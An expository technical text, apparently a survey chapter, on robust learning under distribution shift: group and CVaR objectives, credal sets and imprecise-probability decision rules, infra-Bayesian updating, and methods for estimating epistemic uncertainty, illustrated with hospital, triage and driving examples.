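Suppose a model has error rates of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 30% at ten hospitals. The mean is 7.6% and the worst case is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the objective is 8%, because nine of the ten hospitals are at or below that rate. This keeps one unusual hospital from dominating training, but the objective would still be 8% if the error rate there were 90%.

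The guarantee also requires many environments. For a model fixed in advance, it takes 59 randomly chosen hospitals to be 95% confident that the highest risk among them is at least as high as the risk at 95% of all hospitals. If the new hospital does not resemble a random draw from the same population, distribution shift is again a problem, now at the level of hospitals rather than patients.

### ERM with equal tuning

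In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software library for comparing methods on environments absent from training. Bell and colleagues report that ERM was surprisingly robust in this comparison once it was tuned enough, and that Joshi and colleagues later found the same for spurious correlations. Kamath and colleagues summarise DomainBed's finding more strongly, saying that ERM matched the state of the art when used with current models and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples.

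This does not mean that ERM copes well with new environments, since the specialised methods may fail too. Their theory often requires many varied environments, but Colored MNIST, for example, has only two for training. Designers must also choose settings such as $\lambda$ without data from the environment they care about. In simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues set aside one of three environments to choose these settings, but a hospital with two sites could not easily do the same.

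Tuned ERM is less competitive when the groups are known in advance. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues on CivilComments, group DRO and group reweighting beat ERM by about 9 and 11 points, respectively. Every method had the same tuning budget and the same group labels for validation, so better tuning does not explain the lead. But CivilComments is only one dataset in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. Bell and colleagues found that the best methods also differ between datasets within WILDS, so a result on one may not carry over to another.

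Later studies of what networks learn support a similar view. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Izmailov and colleagues in which ERM learned features that were highly competitive with those learned by group DRO across several problems. If so, a hospital with known groups could train its network by ERM, then use its group labels to retrain the last layer and choose among the resulting models. There is no comparable evidence for any of these methods at a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, because it has no labelled examples to rebalance the data, retrain a layer or select a model.

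## Learning and deciding with sets of probabilities

A hospital with no labelled images from its new scanner may still want to know how far it can trust each forecast. It can replace the single probability of pneumonia with the range of probabilities that are plausible given the evidence, such as 3% to 40%. This range is a simple credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed credal sets in the 1970s as a description of rational belief, and the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of them in 1991.

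### What one distribution cannot express

In a credal set $\mathcal{Q}$, every event $A$ has a lower and an upper probability:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{Q}} P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{P\in\mathcal{Q}} P(A)$$

Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. The lower probability of $A$ is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if $A$ happens, and the upper probability is the least she would sell one for. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomness within each distribution as aleatoric uncertainty and the extent of the set as epistemic uncertainty.

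In the earlier example of a coin toss and an unknown Swahili word, a single distribution gives 50% in both cases. A credal set can be narrow for the coin and run from 0 to 100% for the word.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability distribution can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that black has a probability below 1/3. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that black has a probability above 1/3. With a credal set, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and someone who compares worst cases will make both choices. In the worst case, black wins with probability 0, compared with 1/3 for red, and "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "black or yellow".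 Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, notes that decision rules based on intervals of expected utility can account for this aversion to unknown probabilities. This does not settle whether the aversion is rational.

### Deriving a set from the evidence

Suppose a car has driven a stretch of road $k$ times without crashing. If each drive independently has probability $p$ of a crash, the probability of this record is $(1-p)^k$. That probability is highest at $p = 0$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of $p$ is zero whether $k$ is 10 or 10,000.

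The relative likelihood of a value of $p$ is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value. Here the highest is 1, so the relative likelihood is just $(1-p)^k$. The credal set keeps every value whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$(1-p)^k \ge \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1-\alpha^{1/k}$$

The table gives the highest crash probability that remains plausible.

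| Safe trials | Maximum-likelihood estimate | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.15$ | $\alpha = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 85% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, any crash probability above the limit would have given an unbroken run of safe trials less than a 5% chance. If one of ten trials had ended in a crash, the plausible crash probabilities at that level would run from about 0.2% to 45%. To apply the same method to whole models, a designer keeps every model that makes the training data at least $\alpha$ times as probable as the best-fitting model does, and reports the lowest and highest probability these models predict for a patient.

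A credal set differs from the ambiguity sets that DRO builds by reweighting data. Reweighting ten safe trials cannot produce a crash, but a credal set can include a crash probability of 20%, since that probability could plausibly have produced ten safe trials. Löhr and colleagues therefore control the two kinds of set separately, using $\tau$ for the tail of the outcomes and $\alpha$ for the plausible models.

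The mathematics is closer than this suggests. If $\hat p$ is the observed frequency, the set above is also a KL ball,

$$D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{k},$$

but the divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in KL-based DRO, as it does for generative ambiguity sets, so $p$ can give some probability to an outcome that has never occurred. The radius shrinks as evidence accumulates.

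More data help only if they are relevant, as with the images from the old scanner. Ten thousand safe drives on a dry road narrow the set of accident probabilities to values near zero, regardless of the risk on ice.

### Credal learning theory

A hospital group could use the differences between its sites to judge how different the next site might be. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) develop generalisation bounds for this setting in *Credal Learning Theory*. They start with $N$ training sets, each from its own distribution, infer a credal set from them, and assume that the distribution of the next dataset lies in that set.

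The simplest credal set contains every mixture of the estimated distributions, which are also the distributions that group DRO guards against. A larger set, which allows for contamination, contains every distribution of the form $(1-\varepsilon)P_i + \varepsilon S$, where $P_i$ is the estimate for one site and $S$ is any distribution, and all mixtures of these. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, up to 5% of patients may be of a kind that no site has recorded, including patients with the rare implant. A model with a 4% error rate at every site then has a worst-case error rate of $0.95 \times 4 + 5 = 8.8\%$.

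Caprio and colleagues also derive lower probabilities directly from observed frequencies, and their example shows that the resulting set of probabilities can easily be too small. One dataset has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another has six 5s and two 6s. They set the lower probability of a 4 at 1/3, its smallest frequency in any dataset that contains a 4, because using zero would neglect evidence. But the second dataset has no 4s, so its observed frequencies fall outside the set.

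The bounds have the same form as those for ordinary ERM. Suppose the class is finite and some hypothesis makes no errors under the new distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most a quantity that scales as $\ln|B|/m$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $B$ is the set of hypotheses that err under at least one extreme distribution of the credal set (one that is not a mixture of others). The classical bound uses the whole class instead of $B$. With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the classical bound is 0.0017. If $B$ contained only a thousand of those hypotheses, the new bound would be about 0.0010. In practice nearly every hypothesis will make some errors, so the improvement may be small.

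For infinite classes, the bound on the excess risk is

$$R_P(\hat h) - R_P(h^*) \;\le\; 4\,\sup_{P'}\,\mathfrak{R}_m(P') + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $h^*$ is the best hypothesis in the class, the supremum is over the extreme distributions, and $\mathfrak{R}_m$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. If the credal set contains only one distribution, this is the classical result.

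These theorems concern an empirical risk minimiser fitted to the new dataset, with the credal set affecting only the bound, so they do not describe a model trained at old hospitals and then used at a new one. If the model is used under another distribution in the set, the bound increases by the set's diameter in total variation distance. For the two hospitals whose patients differed in age, that distance is 0.4, so the bound rises by 40 percentage points, although the model's error rate rose by only 3.2 points. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only zero-one loss and assume that the true distribution lies in the credal set. Their experiments use synthetic data.

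Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, tries to bound the worst risk over a credal set after training on data from one of its members. The classical proof assumes realisability, meaning that some hypothesis makes no errors. That hypothesis has no training errors, so the selected one has none either, and a high-risk hypothesis is unlikely to make no errors on a large sample. Cuzzolin finds that an early step of this proof fails with a credal set, because a hypothesis may be perfect under one distribution while the training data come from another, so the selected hypothesis may have training errors.

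Cuzzolin suggests requiring a perfect hypothesis for every distribution in the set, though not necessarily the same one. This restores the zero training error, but if the set is made of mixtures of a few distributions, it requires one hypothesis to be perfect under all of them, because a hypothesis that is perfect under an even mixture of two hospitals must be perfect at both. Even then, the bound he wants does not follow. If the ward's logo and the lungs both identify every pneumonia at the old hospital, a rule based on the logo makes no training errors, however large the sample, but can still fail at the next hospital. Cuzzolin presents his result as a sketch and leaves the general case to later work.

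### Three ways to choose an action

A credal set usually gives each action a range of expected losses, so the hospital needs a rule for comparing ranges. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and the probability of A is between 30% and 70%.

| Treatment | Cost if A | Cost if B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A only | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7 |
| For B only | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| For both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
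| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Gamma-maximin picks the action whose worst expected result is best, so it chooses to treat both diseases, at a cost of 6.

Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other action is better under every distribution in the set. It rejects giving no treatment and keeps the other three options.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Treating both diseases fails this test because, whatever the probability of A, one of the single treatments has an expected cost of 5 or less. A doctor following gamma-maximin therefore chooses a treatment that nobody with a definite probability in the set would choose. The two rules no longer conflict if the doctor may toss a coin between the single treatments, which has an expected cost of 5 under every distribution.

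Gamma-maximin usually picks one action, whereas maximality and E-admissibility often leave several. Having several suits a system that can pass the choice to a doctor, but a system that has to act alone needs a further rule to choose among them.

### Combining a credal set with CVaR

All three rules average the outcomes within each distribution. As Löhr and colleagues point out, they may therefore accept a severe risk whose probability is known, if the action is good on average. CVaR has the opposite weakness, since it guards against the tail of a distribution that may be wrong. Löhr and colleagues combine the two by choosing the forecast $p$ that solves

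$$\min_{p}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_x}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\big[(\ell(p,Y)-v)_+\big].$$

$\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the credal set for the input $x$, and $v$ is the loss threshold from the CVaR formula. The program tries a range of thresholds on held-out data and keeps the one that gives the lowest CVaR.

With $\alpha = 1$, the credal set shrinks to the maximum-likelihood estimate and the rule minimises ordinary CVaR. With $\tau = 1$, the rule becomes Gamma-maximin. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution, and the rule guards against the worst outcome regardless of the evidence.

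The method builds the credal set for an image by passing the image through a trained network and comparing the resulting internal features with those of the 200 most similar training images. Each neighbour counts as a fraction of an observation, from nearly 1 for a close match to nearly 0 for a distant one. If all the neighbours are healthy and $\alpha = 0.95$, the highest plausible probability of disease is 0.5% when their weights add up to 10 and 40% when they add up to 0.1. An unfamiliar image therefore gets a wide range of probabilities even if the network is confident.

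### Results on medical images and a triage problem

Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells, then tested whether the credal sets were wider on other kinds of medical image. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image of another kind has higher epistemic uncertainty than a randomly chosen blood-cell image.

| Unfamiliar images | Local credal sets | Best of six other credal methods |
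|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.906 | 0.780 |
| Skin lesions | 0.962 | 0.788 |
| Retinas | 0.995 | 0.337 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.983 | 0.095 |

A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. All six other methods usually assigned lower uncertainty to the ultrasound images than to the blood cells they had been trained to recognise. Most of them measure disagreement between networks, and networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions for an image unlike any in that data.

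The next experiment tested the complete method on tissue images with five levels of artificial corruption. Its CVaR was equal to or lower than that of the alternatives at every level, and the gap widened as the corruption got worse. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images but lower on badly corrupted ones. However, these results are for log-loss, which heavily penalises a single overconfident mistake. With the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, the advantage did not grow in the same way.

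A simulated triage problem used costs of actions instead of forecast losses.

| Patient | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The training data contained only about six septic patients with unusual symptoms, instead of the 120 expected from their true frequency. A standard network had a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The credal method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 but raised the mean cost to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the network's single forecast also reduced the tail costs, but at roughly three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

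When the training data included 30 of the unusual septic patients, the standard network's CVaR fell to 7.4. The credal method had a CVaR of 6.49, slightly higher than the 6.36 of a credal set taken from an ordinary ensemble. The local sets helped most when data were scarcest.

### A hazard with few observations

The driving task, in which an agent that minimised CVaR took a dangerous short cut, shows what the credal set adds. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The reward is −1 for each step, −8 for a crash and 40 for reaching the goal. The average total reward is 20.4 on the direct road and 14 on the detour.

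Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximised average reward, the second minimised CVaR using the observed crash frequencies, and the third minimised CVaR over a credal set. Each agent planned its route from a fixed dataset in which the car had entered every hazard cell $k$ times, with $k$ between 1 and 50. The experiment used $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, with 150 random datasets and 1,000 drives on each.

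The first agent almost always drove through the hazard. The agent that used CVaR without a credal set did the same while $k$ was small, because its estimated crash probability for a cell with no recorded crash was zero. The credal agent did not crash at any $k$. After eight safe observations of a cell, it still allowed for a crash probability of up to 21% there. Once the data contained enough crashes to estimate the risk, both CVaR agents avoided the direct road.

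The result was the same on a larger map, where the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. With 90 observations per cell, the CVaR agent without a credal set still took the direct route in 73% of datasets, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The credal agent again had a crash rate of zero.

This success depends on sampling the detour's cells often enough for the agent to prefer it, as Löhr and colleagues acknowledge. The dataset contained 1,000 observations of every safe cell, which limited the detour's worst-case crash probability to 4.6%. If every cell had 20 observations and no recorded crash, the worst-case crash probability would be about 91% for the detour and 49% for the direct road, because the detour has more cells. The experiment also did not include a suspected hazard that was actually harmless, where the credal agent might take the detour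 for no benefit.

Löhr and colleagues also admit that their image method depends on the quality of the network's features. If the network maps an image from the new scanner close to familiar ones, the credal set will be narrow. They leave open whether the sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction, which returns sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

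### Credal ensembles trained by DRO

A credal set can also come from several models whose predictions differ. If the networks differ only in their random seed, their predictions vary mainly because of chance in training. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead train each network for a different amount of distribution shift. With five networks, the first four train on the 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of each batch with the largest losses, and the fifth trains on the whole batch. The credal set for a patient runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any network gives.

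With twenty networks trained on CIFAR-10, the method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for credal sets from ordinarily trained networks and 90.6% for a standard ensemble without credal sets. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and tested them on slides from two other centres that used different makes. When the system set aside the cases with the widest credal sets, it was more accurate on the rest than either of two other ensemble methods.

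It is less clear that DRO causes the gains. Löhr and colleagues reimplemented the method with ten networks, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 0.918, the same as credal sets from ordinary training. It scored slightly lower than ordinary training on all six medical datasets in their blood-cell experiment. Although they were promoting a competing method, both methods in this comparison were baselines. Wang and colleagues also report that results hardly changed when the smallest share of each batch rose from 50% to 90%. They consider this a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the strength of the DRO training matters little.

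Comparisons like these depend on how one measures the size of a credal set. Both groups mostly use the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For two classes, a probability range from 40% to 60% has an entropy difference of 0.03 bits, while a range from 0 to 20% has a difference of 0.72 bits, although both are 20 percentage points wide. González-García and colleagues object that the entropy difference has no clear meaning, and propose measuring the distance between the two distributions in the set that are furthest apart.

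### Caution and the size of the set

Gamma-maximin ranks actions only by their highest expected cost over the set of distributions. In the triage problem, suppose a patient does not have flu and the probability of sepsis is between 5% and 40%. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 1 at 5% and 8 at 40%, while intensive care has an expected cost of 7.7 at 5% and 5.6 at 40%. Gamma-maximin chooses intensive care because 7.7 is less than 8. But at 5%, intensive care costs 6.7 more than sending the patient home, whereas at 40%, sending the patient home costs only 2.4 more than intensive care. A rule that minimises the worst regret, meaning the extra expected cost compared with the best action, would send the patient home.

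If the set is very wide, the evidence has little effect on the forecast. As Löhr and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ towards zero, the forecasts approached equal probabilities for every class, whatever the image showed. These forecasts had a good CVaR but a poor average loss. A hospital that judged models by tail loss alone could therefore choose one that gives every patient nearly the same forecast.

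The choice of $\alpha$ is also hard to justify. Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for driving and 0.95 for triage. After ten safe trials, these values allow crash probabilities of up to 17% and 0.5% respectively. For a single unknown probability, a standard large-sample approximation converts $\alpha = 0.15$ to a confidence level of about 95%, and $\alpha = 0.95$ to only about 25%. Designers of simple systems can use this conversion to choose $\alpha$ in a principled way, but it is less helpful for the image method, whose weighted neighbours are not independent trials.

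### Changing one's mind after an observation

Gamma-maximin can lead someone to make a plan and then abandon it when the information she expected arrives. Suppose somebody draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn. The player wins if it is yellow; otherwise she must bet on red or black. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black gives her a 2/3 chance of winning under every distribution, while a plan to bet on red may give her only 1/3, so she plans to bet on black. She then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in the set. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so under Gamma-maximin she now bets on red.

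Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that avoids this reversal. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the framework in 2020 in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Their main motivation was that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so its hypotheses are unlikely to include a complete and correct description of that world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might predict every second digit of a sequence and leave the others open, in which case the agent prepares for the worst values they could take.

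Each member of an infra-Bayesian set is a pair $(\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ works like a probability distribution but need not add up to 1, and $b$ is a constant. A plan with utility $u$ has the value

$$\min_{(\mu,b)}\ \left[\int u\,d\mu + b\right].$$

After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes it has ruled out from $\mu$ and adds the utility it had expected from them to $b$. In the urn example, let $y$ be the probability of yellow. Once the player knows that the ball is not yellow, $b$ is $y$, because she would have won. Betting on red is then worth $1/3 + y$, which may be as low as 1/3. Betting on black is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$ under every distribution, so she keeps to her plan. (The full rule also rescales the values, which does not affect the choice.)

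The drawback of this consistency is that her choice depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow. Another player with the same evidence but no prize for yellow would bet on red. This dependence is defensible for an agent that wants to carry out the best plan it could have made in advance, but it is awkward for a doctor, who is expected to treat two identical patients alike. The original posts are mathematical and contain no experiments.

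The driving agent avoids the issue differently, because it chooses its whole route before setting off and its adversary can choose the crash probability of each cell separately.

### Whether one prior would be enough

A Bayesian would object that the driving experiment discredits only a poor estimate, because eight safe passes do not show that a crash is impossible. With a uniform prior over the crash probability, the probability of a crash on the next trial after $k$ safe ones is $1/(k+2)$, which is 10% for $k = 8$. The probability of a crash when crossing three such cells is about 27%. A Bayesian agent that minimised CVaR with this prior would therefore also have taken the detour, without a credal set. Löhr and colleagues did not include such an agent, so their experiment shows the danger of treating an unobserved event as impossible more clearly than it shows the need for sets of probabilities.

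But the result depends on the prior. An engineer who thinks crashes are rare might use a prior with a mean of 1% and the weight of ten observations. After eight safe trials, the crash probability is then about 0.6% per cell and 1.7% for the road, and the same agent would drive straight through. Both priors are defensible, and eight observations are too few to decide between them. A credal set that includes both priors shows this disagreement, and Gamma-maximin then selects the more cautious action.

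Choosing a credal set is as subjective as choosing a prior, as a Bayesian can point out, and for many single decisions a suitable prior would lead to the same action as the set. But the prior that reproduces the cautious choice can change with the decision. In Ellsberg's urn, it has to give black a probability below 1/3 for one choice and above 1/3 for the other.

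## Training a model to report its own epistemic uncertainty

A Bayesian with a single prior can still express doubt about which model is right by spreading probability over many models. Several machine-learning methods follow this idea, and some train one network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. Researchers disagree about whether such training can work and what it should measure.

### Averaging over models

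Bayesian averaging gives each model $h$ a prior weight $\pi(h)$ and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the training labels. The forecast for a new patient is the weighted average of the models' forecasts:

$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \sum_h w_h\,p_h(y\mid x), \qquad w_h \propto \pi(h)\prod_{i=1}^m p_h(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Suppose two models start with equal weights. For each of ten patients, the first assigns 80% probability to the correct diagnosis and the second assigns 60%. The first model's weight is then $(0.8/0.6)^{10} \approx 18$ times the second's, or about 95% of the total.

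A neural network has far too many possible settings to calculate this sum, so designers approximate it. One simple approximation is a deep ensemble, in which they train perhaps five copies of a network from different random starting weights and average the forecasts equally. The copies tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. Training and running five copies takes about five times as much computation as one.

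### Splitting the uncertainty of a forecast

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For $M$ equally weighted members,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M H(p_j)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M D_{KL}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

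Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' forecasts. The difference, called the mutual information, measures how far the members' forecasts are from their average.

| Two members' forecasts (healthy, sick) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
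| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average forecast, so a hospital that saw only the average could not tell them apart. The members of the first give fairly confident but contradictory forecasts, while both members of the second give the diagnosis a probability of 50%.

The epistemic part can also be read as expected regret, the extra log-loss from using the averaged forecast instead of the true probabilities. Suppose one member of the first ensemble has the true probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that member. The expected regret is then 0.53 bits. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for a Bayesian model, the mutual information at an input equals the expected log-loss regret there. This expectation covers only the models in the average, so it excludes any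 error they share.

### Networks that output a second-order distribution

To avoid training several networks for an ensemble, a designer can train one network to output a second-order distribution, usually a Dirichlet. The network can then give the same forecast with more or less confidence. With two classes, the Dirichlet has two positive parameters. Parameters of (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give the second class an average probability of 10%, but the standard deviation is 9 percentage points for the first pair and about 1 for the second.

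Let $F_x$ be the second-order distribution for input $x$, and let $\theta$ be a vector of class probabilities drawn from it. Evidential learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, and the later posterior networks essentially minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim F_{x_i}}\,\ell(\theta, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}(F_{x_i}\,\|\,F_0)\Big].$$

The first term is the average loss of a forecast drawn from $F_x$. Evidential learning uses the Brier score for $\ell$, and posterior networks use cross-entropy. The second term penalises distance from $F_0$, the flat distribution under which all forecasts are equally plausible, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

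Prior networks, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed in 2018, use examples of unfamiliar inputs as well. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[D_{KL}(F^{\text{sharp}}_{y}\,\|\,F_x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[D_{KL}(F_0\,\|\,F_x)\big],$$

where $F^{\text{sharp}}_{y}$ is concentrated near certainty in the recorded class $y$. The designers thus decide how uncertain the network should be on each kind of input. A hospital could use photographs of animals as the unfamiliar examples, but this would not ensure a flat distribution for images from the new scanner.

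### Why observed outcomes are not enough

Proper scoring rules work for ordinary forecasts because the data contain outcomes drawn from the true distribution. If 30% of similar patients have pneumonia, a forecast of 30% has an expected log-loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 10% and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. With enough patients, the average loss in the data shows the same ordering, so minimising it leads to the true probability.

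Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that this reasoning fails for second-order distributions. The true probability is a fixed 30%, so the data contain no sample of probabilities to learn a distribution from. A second-order distribution describes what the learner knows. One hospital might have seen ten similar patients and another 10,000, with pneumonia in 30% of both groups. The second hospital should be more certain, but the loss on any one patient depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on the amount of evidence behind the forecast.

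Without the penalty, the learner minimises its loss by being completely certain. Under the Brier score, the expected loss of a random forecast equals the loss of its mean plus its variance, so removing the variance always lowers the loss. If five of ten coin tosses come up heads, the average loss is 0.667 for the flat distribution, 0.505 for a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (50, 50), and 0.5 for certainty that the coin is fair. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with every convex loss, at any sample size.

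The penalty prevents complete certainty, but $\lambda$ determines how uncertain the learner is. For the coin with half its tosses heads, the distribution that minimises the loss is roughly a bell curve with variance $\lambda/4$. Its standard deviation is 16 percentage points with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.16 points with $\lambda = 0.00001$. The number of tosses makes no difference, because each toss adds its own penalty. Bengs and colleagues prove that the learner stays uncertain however much data it has if $\lambda$ is too large, and is certain from the start if $\lambda$ is too small. They acknowledge that there may be a range of intermediate values that neither proof covers. Reducing $\lambda$ as the sample grows would help, but the designer would then be setting the learner's uncertainty.

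Their simulations support part of this argument. They split the possible probabilities into 1,000 intervals, which gives the flat distribution an entropy of 9.97 bits. With a fair coin, 1,000 tosses gave an entropy of 4.9 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8.2 bits at $\lambda = 10$. However, 100 tosses at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\lambda = 10$ both gave 6.53 bits. This suggests that the simulations applied the penalty once to the whole sample, in which case uncertainty does fall as data accumulate. The simulations are therefore better evidence that $\lambda$ is arbitrary than that the learner never becomes more certain.

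A Bayesian can accept most of this criticism. With log-loss, $\lambda = 1$ and a single penalty for the whole sample, the minimiser is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which does become more certain with more data but still depends on the prior. The theorems also do not cover the prior-network loss above, because that loss compares the output with target distributions instead of outcomes.

### Random sets and the case for "epistemic AI"

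In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues argue that the field should move beyond single probability distributions, which they think cannot distinguish ignorance from weak evidence. Their "epistemic AI" programme uses credal sets and related tools, including random sets.

A random set assigns probability, or mass, to groups of classes as well as to single classes. Suppose a network puts a mass of 0.5 on pneumonia, 0.1 on healthy and 0.4 on "pneumonia or tuberculosis". The probability of pneumonia is then between 0.5 and 0.9, and that of tuberculosis between 0 and 0.4. The belief in a group is the total mass on that group and on every smaller group or single class within it. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains a network to predict these beliefs and uses the width of the probability range as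 a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them, such as 20.

In training, the target belief is 1 for every group that contains the recorded class and 0 for every other group. The loss is binary cross-entropy plus two small penalties, one for negative masses and one for masses that sum to more than 1. The objection to evidential learning seems to apply here too. Binary cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the best belief in each group is the group's true probability. These probabilities are additive, which leaves no mass on groups of two or more classes and a range of zero width. That is correct with unlimited data, but the loss does not encourage a wider range when data are scarce, so any width must come from how the network happens to fit the sample.

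Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, instead put the imprecision into the labels by giving each example a credal set of plausible label probabilities. They train one network output on the worst-case loss over the set and another on the best-case loss, and treat the gap between the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. The gap measures how imprecise the annotations were, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty on data from an unfamiliar scanner.

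On CIFAR-10, Manchingal and colleagues compare four models from their programme, including the random-set network, with two Bayesian and two ensemble methods. Their models separated familiar from unfamiliar images better and balanced accuracy and calibration better. The independent ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) gives less support to the idea that the way a model represents uncertainty is what matters. The best methods included some that use second-order distributions and some that use credal sets. When a model could skip its most uncertain cases, how the underlying ensemble was built seemed to matter more than which of these two representations it used. A single ordinary network was also highly competitive on that task and did better than evidential methods.

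### Whether epistemic means reducible

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition can contradict mutual information, the field's standard measure. Suppose a new scanner shows fluid as either white or black, and a hospital considers both equally likely. One labelled image from the new scanner would show which is true, but the hospital's training data all come from the old scanner, whose images don't help. The mutual information is 1 bit however many old images the hospital collects, so the measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. Under the definition, the uncertainty is not epistemic, because more training data never reduce it. It is not aleatoric either, because anyone who knows how the new scanner works has no uncertainty.

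One reply is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts this but points out that the definition must then state which data. He distinguishes between epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. A definition based on lack of knowledge avoids the contradiction because it does not imply that any particular data will help.

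An observation can increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose a patient's diagnosis and a laboratory reading are like two independent fair coin tosses. Knowing the reading does not help predict the diagnosis, so all the uncertainty about the diagnosis is aleatoric with respect to the reading. If the hospital learns that the two results match, seeing the reading would reveal the diagnosis exactly. The total uncertainty about the diagnosis is still 1 bit, but all of it is now epistemic.

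Young also tested whether ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty correctly. In his experiment, the probability of a positive label was either 10% or 90%, depending on a fact that the training data did not reveal. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats (0.53 bits), as in the first row of the table of ensembles. He trained an ensemble of eight small networks with log-loss, and all of them moved towards 50%, the best single forecast. The ensemble then resembled the one in the second row, where epistemic uncertainty is zero. Its estimate, averaged over ten repeats, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

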